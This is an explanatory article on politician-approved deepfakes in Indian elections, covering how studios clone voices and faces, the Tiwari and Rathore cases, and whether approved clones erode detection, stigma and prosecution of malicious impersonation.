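# Authorized political deepfakes in India and the norm against synthetic impersonation

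## What an authorized political deepfake is

An authorized political deepfake is realistic synthetic audio or video of a politician that the politician has approved. In April 2024, Narendra Singh Bhati, a resort owner in the Indian state of Rajasthan, answered a call in the cloned voice of Shakti Singh Rathore, a local member of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Rathore had ordered the clone himself, and the script made clear that the voice was artificial. But in The New York Times' *How A.I. Tools Could Change India's Elections* (2024), Bhati recalled that he had not realized this and had said goodbye to Rathore at the end of the call.

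Indian parties have used such material openly since 2020. Nobody had stolen Rathore's voice, so the usual complaint against deepfakes does not apply to his call. But Prateek Waghre, who then ran the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, asked the same newspaper what would happen when deceptive videos later reached voters who had grown used to synthetic messages. It is still unclear whether approved uses make malicious impersonation harder to detect, stigmatize or prosecute.

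*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found that journalists and researchers used "deepfake" variously for images of people who had not consented, any believable AI depiction of a person or event, any use of AI to represent people, and everything that generative AI produces. The first meaning makes "authorized deepfake" a contradiction in terms, and the last includes cartoons and campaign songs. It is more useful to define a deepfake as realistic synthetic audio or video of a person, and to treat consent as a separate question. An authorized deepfake is one that the person depicted has approved, whether or not it is labeled. Malicious impersonation is done without that approval and is meant to deceive or harm.

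### How studios make them

A voice clone is a model that speaks new text in a particular person's voice. It builds on ordinary text-to-speech software, which Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, divide into three parts. A text module determines how to pronounce the words and where the emphasis falls. An acoustic model predicts what the speech should sound like, including rhythm, pitch and the timbre that distinguishes one voice from another. A vocoder turns those predictions into a sound wave.

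Cloning mostly changes the acoustic model. Engineers can train an existing speech model a little further on recordings of the target, and a few seconds to five minutes of audio may be enough. Or they can skip the extra training and use a speaker encoder, which condenses a short clip into a numerical profile of the voice for the model to imitate. Neither method requires the speaker's cooperation. Wired's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024) describes hundreds of thousands of calls in which a clone of Modi's voice, built from speeches available online, endorsed a local candidate.

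Lip-sync dubbing software takes a video and a new soundtrack, often in another language, and changes the speaker's mouth movements to match the sounds and their timing while leaving everything else as it was. Nobody filmed the person saying those words, so there is no real footage to check the result against. *TBDub* (2026), a technical paper on the method, describes a trade-off between three aims: matching the mouth to the audio, keeping the rest of the picture unchanged, and making the movement look natural over time. Older systems redrew only the lower half of the face. Some newer ones process the whole video with a generative model, which handles turned heads and hands in front of the mouth better but can also change parts of the picture that should stay the same.

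The best-known early Indian example is a dubbed video from the 2020 Delhi state election. Manoj Tiwari, who led the BJP in Delhi, recorded an attack on his opponents in Hindi. A voice actor dubbed the speech into Haryanvi, a dialect that many of the city's migrant workers speak and Tiwari does not. A company called Ideaz Factory then transferred the actor's mouth and jaw movements onto Tiwari's face, according to *And I Approve of This Deepfake*, a short account of the technique. Because the actor supplied the voice, a deepfake of this kind doesn't need a voice clone.

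An avatar is a synthetic moving likeness of a person that can speak words the person never recorded. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a small studio in Rajasthan called The Indian Deepfaker, made Rathore's avatar from about five minutes of material. He filmed Rathore in front of a green screen and told him to look straight ahead and move only his lips, because other movement would break the algorithm. Software isolated the face in each frame and measured features such as lip size and gaze direction, and models learned from these data to predict how the face moves. Another program learned the cadence and intonation of his voice.

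Jadoun told The New York Times that getting the face right and syncing the lips to the words often took six to eight hours. The rest was largely automatic. One demonstration produced around 20 personalized video greetings in about four minutes. Jadoun claimed a capacity of 10,000 a day. That is the right order of magnitude, since the demonstration's pace would produce about 7,200 in 24 hours. The studio rented extra processors for large jobs.

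Automated political calls existed before voice cloning. In 2021, according to Analytics India Magazine, voters in Punjab received one from Arvind Kejriwal, then chief minister of Delhi, on behalf of the Aam Aadmi Party. Unlike a conventional recording, which is the same for everyone, a clone can greet each voter by name. Most cloned calls in the 2024 campaign were still one-way. In a two-way call, software turns the voter's speech into text, a large language model (the type of program behind ChatGPT) drafts a reply, and the clone speaks it. When Jadoun demonstrated this to Wired, the replies came late and the program got stuck repeating one phrase. Jadoun admitted that trials on real voters had gone no better. Bhati did mistake a clone for a person, but it is much less clear how many others did.

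Approval is also less specific in two-way calls. Tiwari spoke his accusations himself, in Hindi, before they were dubbed. A politician whose clone answers questions approves the voice and the purpose, but a language model generates the words. Approval can also be open-ended. Manoj Bhagat, a young politician from the Congress Party, the BJP's main national rival, asked Jadoun to keep his voice and image on file for messages on religious holidays and other occasions.

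### Where approval fits among other kinds of fake

Daepp and colleagues interviewed campaign consultants, AI studio founders, fact-checkers and officials in India and Taiwan, and produced the most useful classification so far. They sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or denigrates the person shown.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
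|---|---|---|
| **Promotional portrayal** | Soft fake: a clone of a candidate's voice sings | Auth fake: a candidate's speech, dubbed into other languages |
| **Derogatory portrayal** | Deep roast: a face-swap puts two opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene whose characters bemoan their failures | Deep fake: an altered speech in which a politician makes controversial statements |

"Promotional" refers to how an item portrays its subject, whatever that person says about others, so Tiwari's video is an auth fake even though it attacked the opposition. AI use is sometimes obvious from a label or watermark the maker added, but more often from a cartoonish or exaggerated look. Daepp and colleagues use "deepfake" only for items that are derogatory and hide their use of AI, which is much narrower than everyday usage. They do so because trackers of AI misuse had been counting approved and harmless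 items together with hostile ones.

This scheme has no separate axis for approval, which appears only in the description of one cell, and real cases do not always fit. A candidate may well approve a clone that sings, so a soft fake can be authorized too. But Congress accounts shared cloned voices of Bollywood stars endorsing the party, which drew warnings from election officials and at least three police complaints. Such a false endorsement can be malicious even if it flatters the star. It hides the AI and does not mock the star, so it would fit best among the auth fakes, except that the star never agreed.

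The distinction between obvious and hidden AI use is no clearer. The maker of Rathore's call made the AI use obvious by disclosing it, but Bhati still missed it. *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026) avoids this problem by classifying synthetic media by realism instead. Glowfakes are realistic and positive, darkfakes are realistic and negative, fanfakes are unrealistic and positive, and foefakes are unrealistic and negative. A realistic, positive dubbed speech is a glowfake whether or not it is labeled. But the scheme doesn't account for consent, so clones made with and without permission can get the same name.

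### Three kinds of consent

A deepfake is authorized when the person it portrays consents to it. Rathore consented by sitting in front of the camera. His consent means that no one took his voice without permission, but it does not protect the person who answers the phone.

An authorized deepfake can therefore still deceive its audience. The falsehood usually lies outside the political message. Rathore supports Modi's programs but did not telephone Bhati, and Tiwari accused the opposition but does not speak Haryanvi. Abhishek Pasupulety, an executive at iToConnect, which placed AI calls for politicians before the 2023 state elections, told Wired that voters had turned up at party offices delighted that the candidate had called them by name. iToConnect sells such calls and has an interest in stories of their success, but Pasupulety was also admitting that voters thanked candidates for calls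 the candidates had not made. Sam Gregory, director of the human rights organization Witness, objected in the same article that "delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception".

The consent of the person addressed is a separate question. Campaigns do not ask voters in advance whether they will take a call from a machine, and a voter who believes the politician is on the line cannot consent to talking to one. A disclosure at the start lets listeners hang up, but only if they understand it. Shukla (2024), in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, doubts that labels achieve much where most people do not yet know what they mean. Shortly before the 2024 Indian election, the United States banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited calls, even when the speaker has agreed to the use of their voice. The use of voters' personal data raises a similar problem.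 Rathore worked from a list he said came "from the party", which identified people who had benefited from government programs.

A deepfake of a dead person can be authorized only by **whoever speaks for the dead**, and campaigns have disagreed about who that is. J. Jayalalithaa, a former chief minister of the southern state of Tamil Nadu, died in 2016. In 2024 a company placed calls in her voice endorsing a candidate, with her party's permission but not her family's. Vijay Vasanth, a Congress politician, had a claim to speak for his dead father as his son, but he was also the candidate his father's likeness endorsed. A party or an heir who gives permission may gain from it, unlike an ordinary guardian of someone's reputation.

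### Elections and regulators in India

Indians elect their national parliament and state assemblies separately, so some part of the country votes in most years. The Election Commission of India (ECI), a constitutional body, runs both kinds of election. During campaigns it holds parties and candidates to its Model Code of Conduct, most of which has no statutory backing. Since May 2024 it has also sent parties three advisories on synthetic media. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) oversees online platforms. Its IT Rules of 2021 set out what they must do to keep legal immunity for their users' posts. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* reports that amendments from February 2026 require disclosure and traceability of AI-generated content.

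Indian politicians have a reason to use this technology that has little to do with deception, which is to reach voters who speak other languages. The country has 22 official languages and many dialects, and a leader who campaigns in Hindi needs translation in much of the south. Modi has used Bhashini, a government-built translation system, to turn his Hindi into Tamil as he spoke. Dubbing and cloning serve the same purpose while keeping the leader's own face or voice.

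Much of the material is sent over WhatsApp. The BJP's volunteers maintain a very large network of WhatsApp groups, and Shukla notes that the messages in it stay mostly out of public view. Tiwari's video went to 5,800 groups. Raj Abhishek, a political consultant in the eastern state of Bihar, told BOOM in *Loudspeakers to Language Models* that the cost of sending a WhatsApp message had fallen from 80 paise (0.8 rupees) to 6 paise. His firm was sending AI videos of Modi speaking local dialects straight to voters' inboxes. Outsiders can count public posts, but they learn about private messages largely from recipients who forward them and companies that describe their own work.

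After the 2020 Delhi election, the next relevant elections were the state polls of late 2023, when companies were already placing voice-cloned calls in bulk. The general election followed in seven phases from April 19 to June 1, 2024, with nearly a billion eligible voters. Maharashtra voted in November 2024 and Bihar in late 2025. In March 2026 the ECI announced polls for Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry, with 174 million eligible voters, and the chief election commissioner warned against deepfakes at the announcement (Telangana Today, *EC warns against AI deepfakes while announcing Assembly poll dates*, 2026). These were the first state elections after MeitY's February amendments. *Assembly Polls 2026* (Rizwan, 2026) reported that three sitting governments lost in the May 4 count, with the BJP winning West Bengal, Congress winning Kerala, and a two-year-old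 party led by the film star Vijay winning Tamil Nadu.

Seven more states are due to vote between February and December 2027: Goa, Gujarat, Punjab, Himachal Pradesh, Uttarakhand, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur. In October, Nanjappa (2026) reported in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* that intelligence agencies already expect AI-generated videos of senior politicians in these states and are watching Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur most closely.

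## How approved impersonation could weaken the norm against the unapproved kind

Waghre's question about voters who grow used to synthetic messages combines at least three worries. Approved clones might make malicious ones harder to detect, make people less inclined to condemn them, or make it harder to convict whoever produced them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a country could become very bad at spotting fakes and still punish the few people it caught. All three worries concern the same norm, the shared expectation that people do not fake another person's speech and will be condemned if they do.

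Most of the theorists behind these arguments wrote about malicious fakes or about norms in general. Applying their work to approved clones requires an extra inference, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

### Detection

If politicians never approved synthetic clips of themselves, proof that a clip was synthetic would almost be proof of wrongdoing. Once campaigns publish their own synthetic clips, showing that a clip is synthetic no longer implies that anyone did something wrong.

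Invented numbers can illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 10,000 clips of politicians, 100 of them malicious deepfakes and the rest real, and a detector catches 90% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. It flags 90 malicious clips and 495 real ones, so 15.4% of the flagged clips are malicious. If campaigns replace 900 of the real clips with authorized synthetic ones, the detector flags 810 of those and 450 of the remaining real clips, and the malicious share drops to 6.7%.

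| Invented scenario | Malicious clips flagged | Authorized clips flagged | Real clips flagged | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect detector, no authorized clips | 90 | 0 | 495 | 15.4% (90 of 585) |
| Imperfect detector, 900 authorized clips | 90 | 810 | 450 | 6.7% (90 of 1,350) |
| Perfect detector, no authorized clips | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% (100 of 100) |
| Perfect detector, 900 authorized clips | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% (100 of 1,000) |

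The imperfect detector catches the same 90 malicious clips either way, but fact-checkers now have to review an average of 15 flagged clips to find each one, up from 6.5. A team with time for only 585 checks would now find about 39 of the 90 malicious clips, when before it could have found them all.

Better detection alone does not solve this. Even with a perfect detector, the malicious share of flagged clips falls from 100% to 10%. If there are *m* malicious clips and *a* authorized ones, that share cannot exceed *m*/(*m* + *a*) for any detector that tests only whether a clip is synthetic and catches both kinds equally well.

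The fact-checkers lack information about consent, which labels could supply if impostors could not copy them. If every authorized clip carried a label the fact-checkers could trust, they could set aside 810 of the 1,350 flags immediately. Of the remaining 540, 16.7% would be malicious, which is slightly better than before campaigns started using clones, because there are fewer real clips to cause false alarms. If only half the authorized clips carried such a label, 9.5% of the remaining flags would be malicious.

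The detection claim therefore holds only if authorized clips are numerous relative to malicious ones and their approval is hard to verify. It would fail if most authorized clips carried reliable labels, or if fact-checkers already asked the campaign whether it had made a clip instead of checking whether the clip was synthetic. The error rates and clip counts above are invented, and real error rates can only come from tests.

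Approved calls could also make ordinary listeners less suspicious of impostors. An odd cadence in a politician's voice might once have led someone to hang up, but a person who has had a dozen approved calls may just assume that the party is calling again. An impostor could even pass for the party by announcing at the start that the voice is artificial.

### Denials of real recordings

Detection can also fail when people dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called the benefit to the person recorded the liar's dividend. Someone caught on tape could produce a fake recording that contradicts the real one, but an expert might expose it. Calling the real recording a deepfake is much easier. Chesney and Citron argued that this excuse becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes, so successful public education increases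 the dividend.

Approved clones make many people aware that voices can be cloned. They also give politicians a more specific excuse when an embarrassing recording leaks, because someone whose party has commissioned a clone of their voice can suggest that somebody misused it. Provenance data would not help much, since a secret recording never carries its subject's signature. Experiments would be needed to show whether such denials persuade voters.

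The philosopher Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, worried about slower and more general damage. People rely on each other's word for most of what they know about public events, and Rini argued that recordings help keep those accounts accurate. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a lie. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, but the reporter had recorded the conversation on a phone. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, but the public did not believe him and he soon resigned. More often, Rini thought, recordings have an effect without anyone playing them, because people who know that a camera may have been running have a reason to be accurate even if they are not especially honest.

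On Rini's account, deepfakes threaten this arrangement even if nobody believes them. The public only has to watch a few prolonged disputes over whether an important recording is real. After that, a recording becomes a form of testimony, and its reliability depends on the reputation of whoever made it. Don Fallis, another philosopher, similarly argued in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that once fakes are cheap and easy to make, video would be "no more probative, than a drawing".

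An approved deepfake already has the status that Rini feared for recordings in general. Tiwari's dubbed video looks like evidence that he spoke Haryanvi, but it is only the BJP's word that he stands by the message. Still, approved clips could lead to the collapse Rini describes only indirectly. That collapse depends on public disputes over recordings, and an approved clip rarely starts one because the person in it agrees that it is fake.

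### Stigma

The claim about stigma depends on what sustains a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that a social norm rests on two beliefs. People believe that enough others in their group follow the rule (empirical expectations). They also believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (normative expectations). People prefer to comply only as long as they hold both beliefs, so a norm's stability depends much more on these beliefs than on whether people personally like the rule.

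Bicchieri models this with a prisoner's dilemma, which fits two rival campaigns well. Each campaign does best if it fakes the other's leader while the other holds back, and worst if it alone holds back. Both prefer mutual restraint to mutual faking. Without a norm, each does better by faking, no matter what the other does, so both fake. A norm backed by sanctions changes the payoffs so that a campaign does better by holding back if its rival does too. There are then two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both fake. If the norm against impersonation works like this, it might hold for years and then fail quickly.

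How quickly the norm weakens depends on how much violation each person will tolerate before giving up on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a large group of thieves moving into an honest community. The residents gradually stop expecting honesty from each other, and then see no reason to be honest themselves.

Political leaders who use clones openly could change both of the beliefs Bicchieri describes. Campaign workers see mainstream parties release realistic synthetic speech and see that nobody objects. During the 2024 campaign, Modi reposted an AI-made meme of himself dancing and called such creativity "truly a delight", according to *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes*, an essay by Vandinika Shukla and the security expert Bruce Schneier published on Schneier on Security. The meme was harmless, but others who make such videos could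 reasonably conclude that they don't need to ask permission first.

Whether approved impersonation weakens the norm depends on whether people see it as the same behavior as the unapproved kind. If voters think of Rathore's call as faking a voice, then respectable politicians are openly breaking the norm without consequences. If they think of it as a new sort of recorded message, he hasn't broken the norm. Bicchieri's theory does not settle which it is, and the audience often lacks the information to decide, because it can't tell from the clip whether the person imitated gave consent.

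Bicchieri describes cases of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately dislike what everyone is doing, but each takes the others' silence for approval. Stigma against impersonation could fade in this way without anyone's private opinion changing. A survey in which most voters disapprove of malicious deepfakes would therefore not be enough to show that the stigma had survived. Researchers would also have to ask voters what they think other voters condemn and whether they expect anyone to be punished.

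The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival account by Brennan and colleagues, in which private opinion matters more. On this account, a norm exists when a significant share of a group personally supports a principle and a significant share knows this. Campaigns' behavior is not part of the definition, so visible cloning matters only if it changes people's attitudes or their knowledge of each other's attitudes. On either account, the stigma claim would be wrong if people exposed to approved clones kept condemning unapproved ones as strongly as before and expected others to do the same.

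### Prosecution

If no politician used clones, a prosecutor could begin by showing that the politician in a clip never said the words, and most people would see that something was wrong. When campaigns routinely use clones, this proves very little, because it is also true of approved clips such as Tiwari's in Haryanvi. The prosecutor then has to show that the person depicted did not consent and that the maker intended to deceive, which are harder to establish.

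Chesney and Citron, writing about US law, opposed a flat ban on deepfakes, partly because it would also cover routine edits that make footage clearer and would discourage experiments in art, history and education. They considered a narrower law that would require proof of intent to deceive and of serious harm. Even this worried them, because intent is often ambiguous and officials could use the ambiguity to go after their opponents.

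Authorized use would add to that ambiguity. A defendant could claim that they thought the party had approved the clip, or that they had copied a format the party itself used. The politician might have to testify about exactly what they had licensed, and someone like Bhagat, whose approval was open-ended, would be easy to confuse on that point.

However, missing consent is not always hard to prove. Often the politician will deny having approved the clip and people will believe the denial, especially if the clip is insulting. Proving it is harder with flattering or plausible material, such as a false endorsement of an ally. The prosecution claim would be wrong if police and courts handled complaints from politicians who use clones just as readily as complaints from those who don't. It would also be irrelevant if most cases failed before a court considered consent. Chesney and Citron note that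 the maker of a deepfake may be anonymous or in another country.

Another reason to punish impersonation depends less on consent. US laws forbid impersonating government officials, and the legal scholar Helen Norton, whom Chesney and Citron cite, defends these laws by arguing that such lies harm the public as well as the official. Listeners who are wrong about who is speaking cannot properly judge what they hear. By that reasoning, an undisclosed clone misleads listeners about the source even if the politician ordered it. Approved cloning would do less to weaken a law that treated listeners as the victims, but such a law would also restrict some of what Indian campaigns now do with their own leaders' voices.

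### Why open use might sharpen the norm

The erosion argument assumes that people who get used to approved clones will stop distinguishing them from unapproved ones, but they might come to see the difference more clearly. A politician who says openly that a clip is synthetic and that they approved it draws attention to permission. Over time, a vague dislike of fakes could turn into a precise rule against cloning anyone without their consent.

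There is a good moral argument for such a rule. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter (2021) holds that the most distinctive wrong of a deepfake is portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. A person's face and voice are closely tied to their identity, and de Ruiter thinks protection against their manipulation should be a fundamental moral right. On this view, Rathore's clone does not commit the wrong of a malicious clone even in a milder form, so people can accept it without conceding anything about malicious clones.

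Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, reaches a similar position by asking who has authority over a person's image. According to Kirkpatrick, earlier accounts located the wrong in harm to the victim, to public knowledge or to society. Those accounts have difficulty with the cloned film stars who appeared to endorse Congress, since a flattering clip may do its subject little obvious damage. If the wrong is overriding someone's authority over their own image, the stars have a complaint whether or not the clips harmed them.

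De Ruiter's test is also stricter than a signed permission, because it depends on what the person would be willing to appear saying. A politician who agreed to festival greetings has not agreed to an attack on a rival, and a two-way clone can say things the politician would never have accepted. Under a norm based on this test, some clips would be wrong even though a studio had permission to make them.

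Bicchieri's theory gives some support to the idea that people could learn to distinguish approved impersonation from the unapproved kind. Bicchieri argues that people learn norms by sorting situations into types, and they learn to accept gifts but not bribes, even though either can be an envelope of money. Widespread gift-giving doesn't obviously make people tolerate bribery, although it does let those who take bribes call them gifts. Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from moral ones, which people follow regardless of what others do. People can reasonably excuse not paying their dues by saying that everyone else does the same, but they can't excuse an atrocity that way. If voters see faking someone without consent as an injury to that person, the norm against it may be closer to the moral kind, and visible cloning by politicians would damage it much less.

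The 2024 campaign offers some evidence that the norm against unapproved impersonation did not sharpen. Shukla and Schneier describe a clip that Congress posted to its six million Instagram followers, which put Modi's likeness onto a singer performing a song called "Chor" ("thief") and used a clone of his voice to criticize his ties to business tycoons. Modi presumably had not agreed to it. The clip was obviously satire, so it may fall outside a norm that is mainly about deception. But Congress posted it while its own politicians were commissioning approved clones, so the party was clearly not following a rule against impersonating people without their consent.

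A norm based on the impersonated person's consent would also fail to take the listener into account. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (Flattery and Miller, 2024) reports a "rising counter-chorus" of writers who think that deepfakes are not essentially bad, then examines which people involved in a deepfake fail to be honest, and how. If the norm came to depend entirely on consent, it might protect politicians better than it does now but give voters less protection.

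### What voters and politicians might learn

Approved clones could also teach voters, with little harm, that anyone can fake a voice. Someone who learns this from a festival greeting may be slower to believe a scandalous recording the night before an election. But the same lesson increases the liar's dividend, making it easier for politicians to dismiss real recordings as fake. That harm grows if people learn only to doubt everything instead of checking where a clip came from. Labelled clips seem better suited to teaching people to check, since they give them something to check.

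Rini expected the second outcome, but had to deal with an obvious objection. People have known for decades that photographs are easy to alter, and public life has survived Photoshop. Rini gave four reasons to think that recordings are different:

- Video and audio feel more like reality than still pictures do, so losing confidence in them is a bigger shock.
- Machine learning lets a faker answer a challenge quickly with a second, matching clip. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said that no camera had caught it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which would prove less if anyone could produce such videos overnight.
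- Fakers can produce false videos in bulk, until people stop trusting any source.
- When people doubt a photograph, they ask for the video. Nothing comparable stands behind the video.

The last of the four reasons seems the best, but none of them has much to do with consent. They would apply almost as strongly in a country where no politician had ever approved a clone, so it is hard to blame approved use for more than a small part of the damage. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes the predictions of both Fallis and Rini and argues that deepfakes are not particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation.

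Rini also considered a more optimistic view, that people should never have trusted recordings so much and would be better off without the habit, but replied that the transition would be harmful even if this were true. Nobody alive in a rich country has lived without recordings as a check on what people say, and people there might become gullible or paranoid before they learned to manage. If that is right, a gradual introduction to deepfakes through harmless, labelled clips looks better than a sudden one through a hoax.

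A candidate who has paid for a voice clone may also learn to protect it, because every counterfeit makes the approved calls less believable. The candidate then has a reason to label clips, keep a record of each one, and complain when somebody else uses the voice. Good records would weaken the claim about prosecution, because a campaign that logs every clip it approves can show that a particular clip is not on the list, which is better evidence than a politician's word.

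This incentive encourages candidates to defend their own voices but not to leave their opponents' alone. The liar's dividend also creates an opposing incentive. A politician who fears leaks may prefer the public to be unsure which recordings are real, and a complete public log of approved clips would make that uncertainty harder to maintain.

Shukla and Schneier argue more broadly that AI was a net benefit to Indian democracy in 2024. They cite an estimate that parties spent US$50 million on authorized AI content, and say that campaigns used AI mostly for ordinary political work, especially reaching voters. They list translation as a benefit, and hope that two-way tools will eventually let rural and poorer voters put their demands to representatives directly. They acknowledge that nonconsensual deepfakes can make it harder to tell truth from fiction, but think consensual ones are likely to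 make democracy more accessible.

The part about language is convincing, but the overall verdict is less so. Shukla and Schneier call the authorized content largely successful without citing any evidence of its effect on voters. They also wrote just after a single election, too early to see a norm erode. They could be right about 2024 even if the erosion argument proves right about later elections. And they discuss Rathore's personalized messages under the heading "Deepfakes without the deception", which does not fit Bhati's experience.

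## Press reports: living politicians cloned with their consent

Most public knowledge of approved cloning in India comes from journalists, because studios and politicians have often invited them to watch. Their reports help establish who agreed to each clone and what recipients knew about it. Even in the most famous case, the evidence of consent is weaker than later retellings suggest.

### The Tiwari videos of 2020

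Two dubbed videos of Manoj Tiwari, one in Haryanvi and one in English, spread on WhatsApp on February 7, 2020, the day before Delhi voted. In both, Tiwari accused Arvind Kejriwal's government of breaking its promises and asked people to press the button marked with the lotus, the BJP's symbol. Voters could not have learned from the press before voting that the clips were synthetic, because VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election Campaign* (2020) came out ten days after the election.

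According to VICE, the BJP's social media team in Delhi worked with The Ideaz Factory, and the party scripted, vetted and approved the speech. The firm trained its lip-sync software on Tiwari's speeches and used an actor because it could not yet synthesize Tiwari's voice. Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the party's team, said the Haryanvi video did so well that the party went ahead with the English one for "urban Delhi voters".

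Nobody told viewers about the dubbing. Bakshi proudly said that housewives in one WhatsApp group had found it heartening to hear their leader speak their language. A few group members noticed something odd about the mouth, but Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, could not establish that the clips were fake when VICE asked it to check them. Sagar Vishnoi, the firm's chief strategist, later conceded in The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake* that the video should have carried a disclaimer saying the voice was not Tiwari's.

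It is unclear what Tiwari agreed to. *And I Approve of This Deepfake* reports that he recorded the attack in Hindi and the firm only changed the language. The Logical Indian describes the source as an old video in which Tiwari discussed the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, a disputed law from 2019, and VICE also writes that the deepfake had him saying things he never said. If they are right, Tiwari did not make these accusations on camera in any language. He led the party in Delhi and may well have approved the plan, but neither article quotes him doing so, and they document only the party's approval.

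The party withdrew even that after the story broke. Bakshi told another outlet that the "BJP is the victim of this technology", and that someone had altered a Facebook video of Tiwari and sent it to the party. Vishnoi refused to discuss who had commissioned the work. But Nilesh Christopher, who broke the story, recalled in National Herald's *First time in Delhi elections, BJP uses deepfake on WhatsApp* that the company had at first said it had an arrangement with the BJP.

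Bakshi's first story is much more believable. He gave it before any outcry gave him a reason to change it, it explained why there was a second video, and it matched what the firm said at the time. Still, the reversal makes consent a less reliable way to separate acceptable clones from criminal ones. If a party can order a clip, boast about it and then report itself as the victim, police cannot rely on the party to tell them whether it approved. The Election Commission had no ready answer either, according to the title of BOOM's *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row, EC Unclear How To Respond*.

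Tarunima Prabhakar, a cofounder of Tattle, which archives material that circulates on WhatsApp, had raised a related problem with VICE, that if parties may use only some kinds of deepfake, a lot depends on who defines the permitted kinds. Vishnoi's definition was generous. He told The Logical Indian that the Tiwari video was not a deepfake at all, because the intent behind it was harmless.

### Greetings by name and live translation in 2023

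By the Rajasthan state election of November 2023, studios no longer needed a voice actor. Al Jazeera's *Deepfake democracy* reports that Jadoun's company cloned the voice of Ashok Gehlot, the state's Congress chief minister, and that Gehlot's team used the clone in WhatsApp messages that greeted each voter by name. Tiwari's team had needed a new recording for each language, while a voice model could add a new name at almost no cost.

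Production had also become faster, although it is hard to say by how much because Jadoun's figures differ. He said in South China Morning Post's *India's politics becomes an AI arms race as deepfakes threaten elections* that a 60-second video used to take his team 15 days, but he told Shukla it used to take seven days. In both interviews he said a deepfake now took less than three minutes and needed only one image of the target. That applies to a simple face swap, since a convincing avatar like Rathore's still took hours of adjustment.

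Modi's use of translation software around the same time was much more transparent. In December 2023 he addressed a crowd in the northern city of Varanasi at an event celebrating its links with Tamil Nadu. According to Schneier on Security, he asked the audience to put on earphones and announced that they would hear his "new AI technology" translate his Hindi into Tamil. They could see him speaking Hindi while they heard the translation. This was machine interpretation, not a deepfake, and nobody pretended that Modi knew Tamil.

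Studios also offered to translate Modi so that he seemed to be speaking the other language himself. Muonium AI, a company run by Senthil Nayagam in southern India, gave Shukla a sample of the prime minister's monthly radio program in regional languages. Open's *Living Dangerously with Deepfakes* describes the usual method as dubbing a real speech, as in Tiwari's video, but with a clone of the speaker's own voice instead of an actor. Muonium's sample shows that the company could do this, but not that Modi's office had ordered it.

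### How a studio cloned Shakti Singh Rathore

The best-documented production is the one that led to Bhati's phone call. The New York Times watched Jadoun clone Rathore in April 2024, and its account shows when Rathore consented and when voters learned that he was not really speaking.

1. Rathore sat down in front of a video camera in Jadoun's office, wearing a saffron scarf with the party's logo. Jadoun told him to talk as though the voter were sitting right in front of him. The studio came away with an audio recording, profile shots and video. Rathore consented by taking part in this session.
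2. Jadoun used open-source AI systems, with some code of his own, to build models of Rathore's face and voice. From then on the studio could make him say anything.
3. The campaign supplied the words and the names. In the videos that BJP workers were sending, an avatar told a particular voter about the government benefits that voter had received and asked for their vote.
4. Software generated the speech, which could be in a regional language, and fitted the lips to it.
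5. The messages went out as WhatsApp videos and as phone calls in the cloned voice. Jadoun said that his studio labeled its videos "A.I. generated" and that its chatbots announced themselves as AI voices. This was the first point at which a voter could have known.
6. The studio recorded and transcribed the calls, both to check their quality and to train its AI. In them, a chatbot asked about local government programs such as free electricity. Rathore also received information about who had not picked up.

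Rathore therefore consented before the messages were made, and The New York Times doesn't describe him approving each one afterward. That may not matter much for a greeting in Hindi, but it matters more when his avatar makes a promise in a language he doesn't know, because he has to trust the studio's translation. The newspaper also doesn't mention anyone asking voters whether the studio could keep their answers as training data.

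Sources disagree about whether Rathore's messages disclosed the use of AI. *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) lists them among those with no AI disclaimer. The New York Times has better evidence, at least for the calls, because it looked into one and found that the script made the use of AI clear. But its only evidence that the studio labeled every video is Jadoun's word, and Dhanuraj and colleagues may have seen unlabeled copies. Jadoun himself did not claim much for announcements, calling a message at the start of the call "the only thing we can do" in Outlook's *The Rise of AI Deception in Elections*.

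The New York Times also describes chatbot calls as if they were already in use, but Jadoun told Outlook that he had only tested the two-way system in one small part of Rajasthan. He claimed to have cut the delay before each reply to about 300 milliseconds, which would feel natural in conversation, but the replies came late in the demonstration he gave to Wired.

### What it cost

Rathore said he had spent about $24,000 of his own money to reach 1.2 million people by video and phone, which he called an investment in his future with the party. That is two cents a person, or about 1.7 rupees at the exchange rate of the time. Sumit Savara, a consultant who had offered automated calls to a party in Rajasthan, gave Outlook a similar price of about two rupees per personalized call in batches of 10,000, which comes to around $240 a batch.

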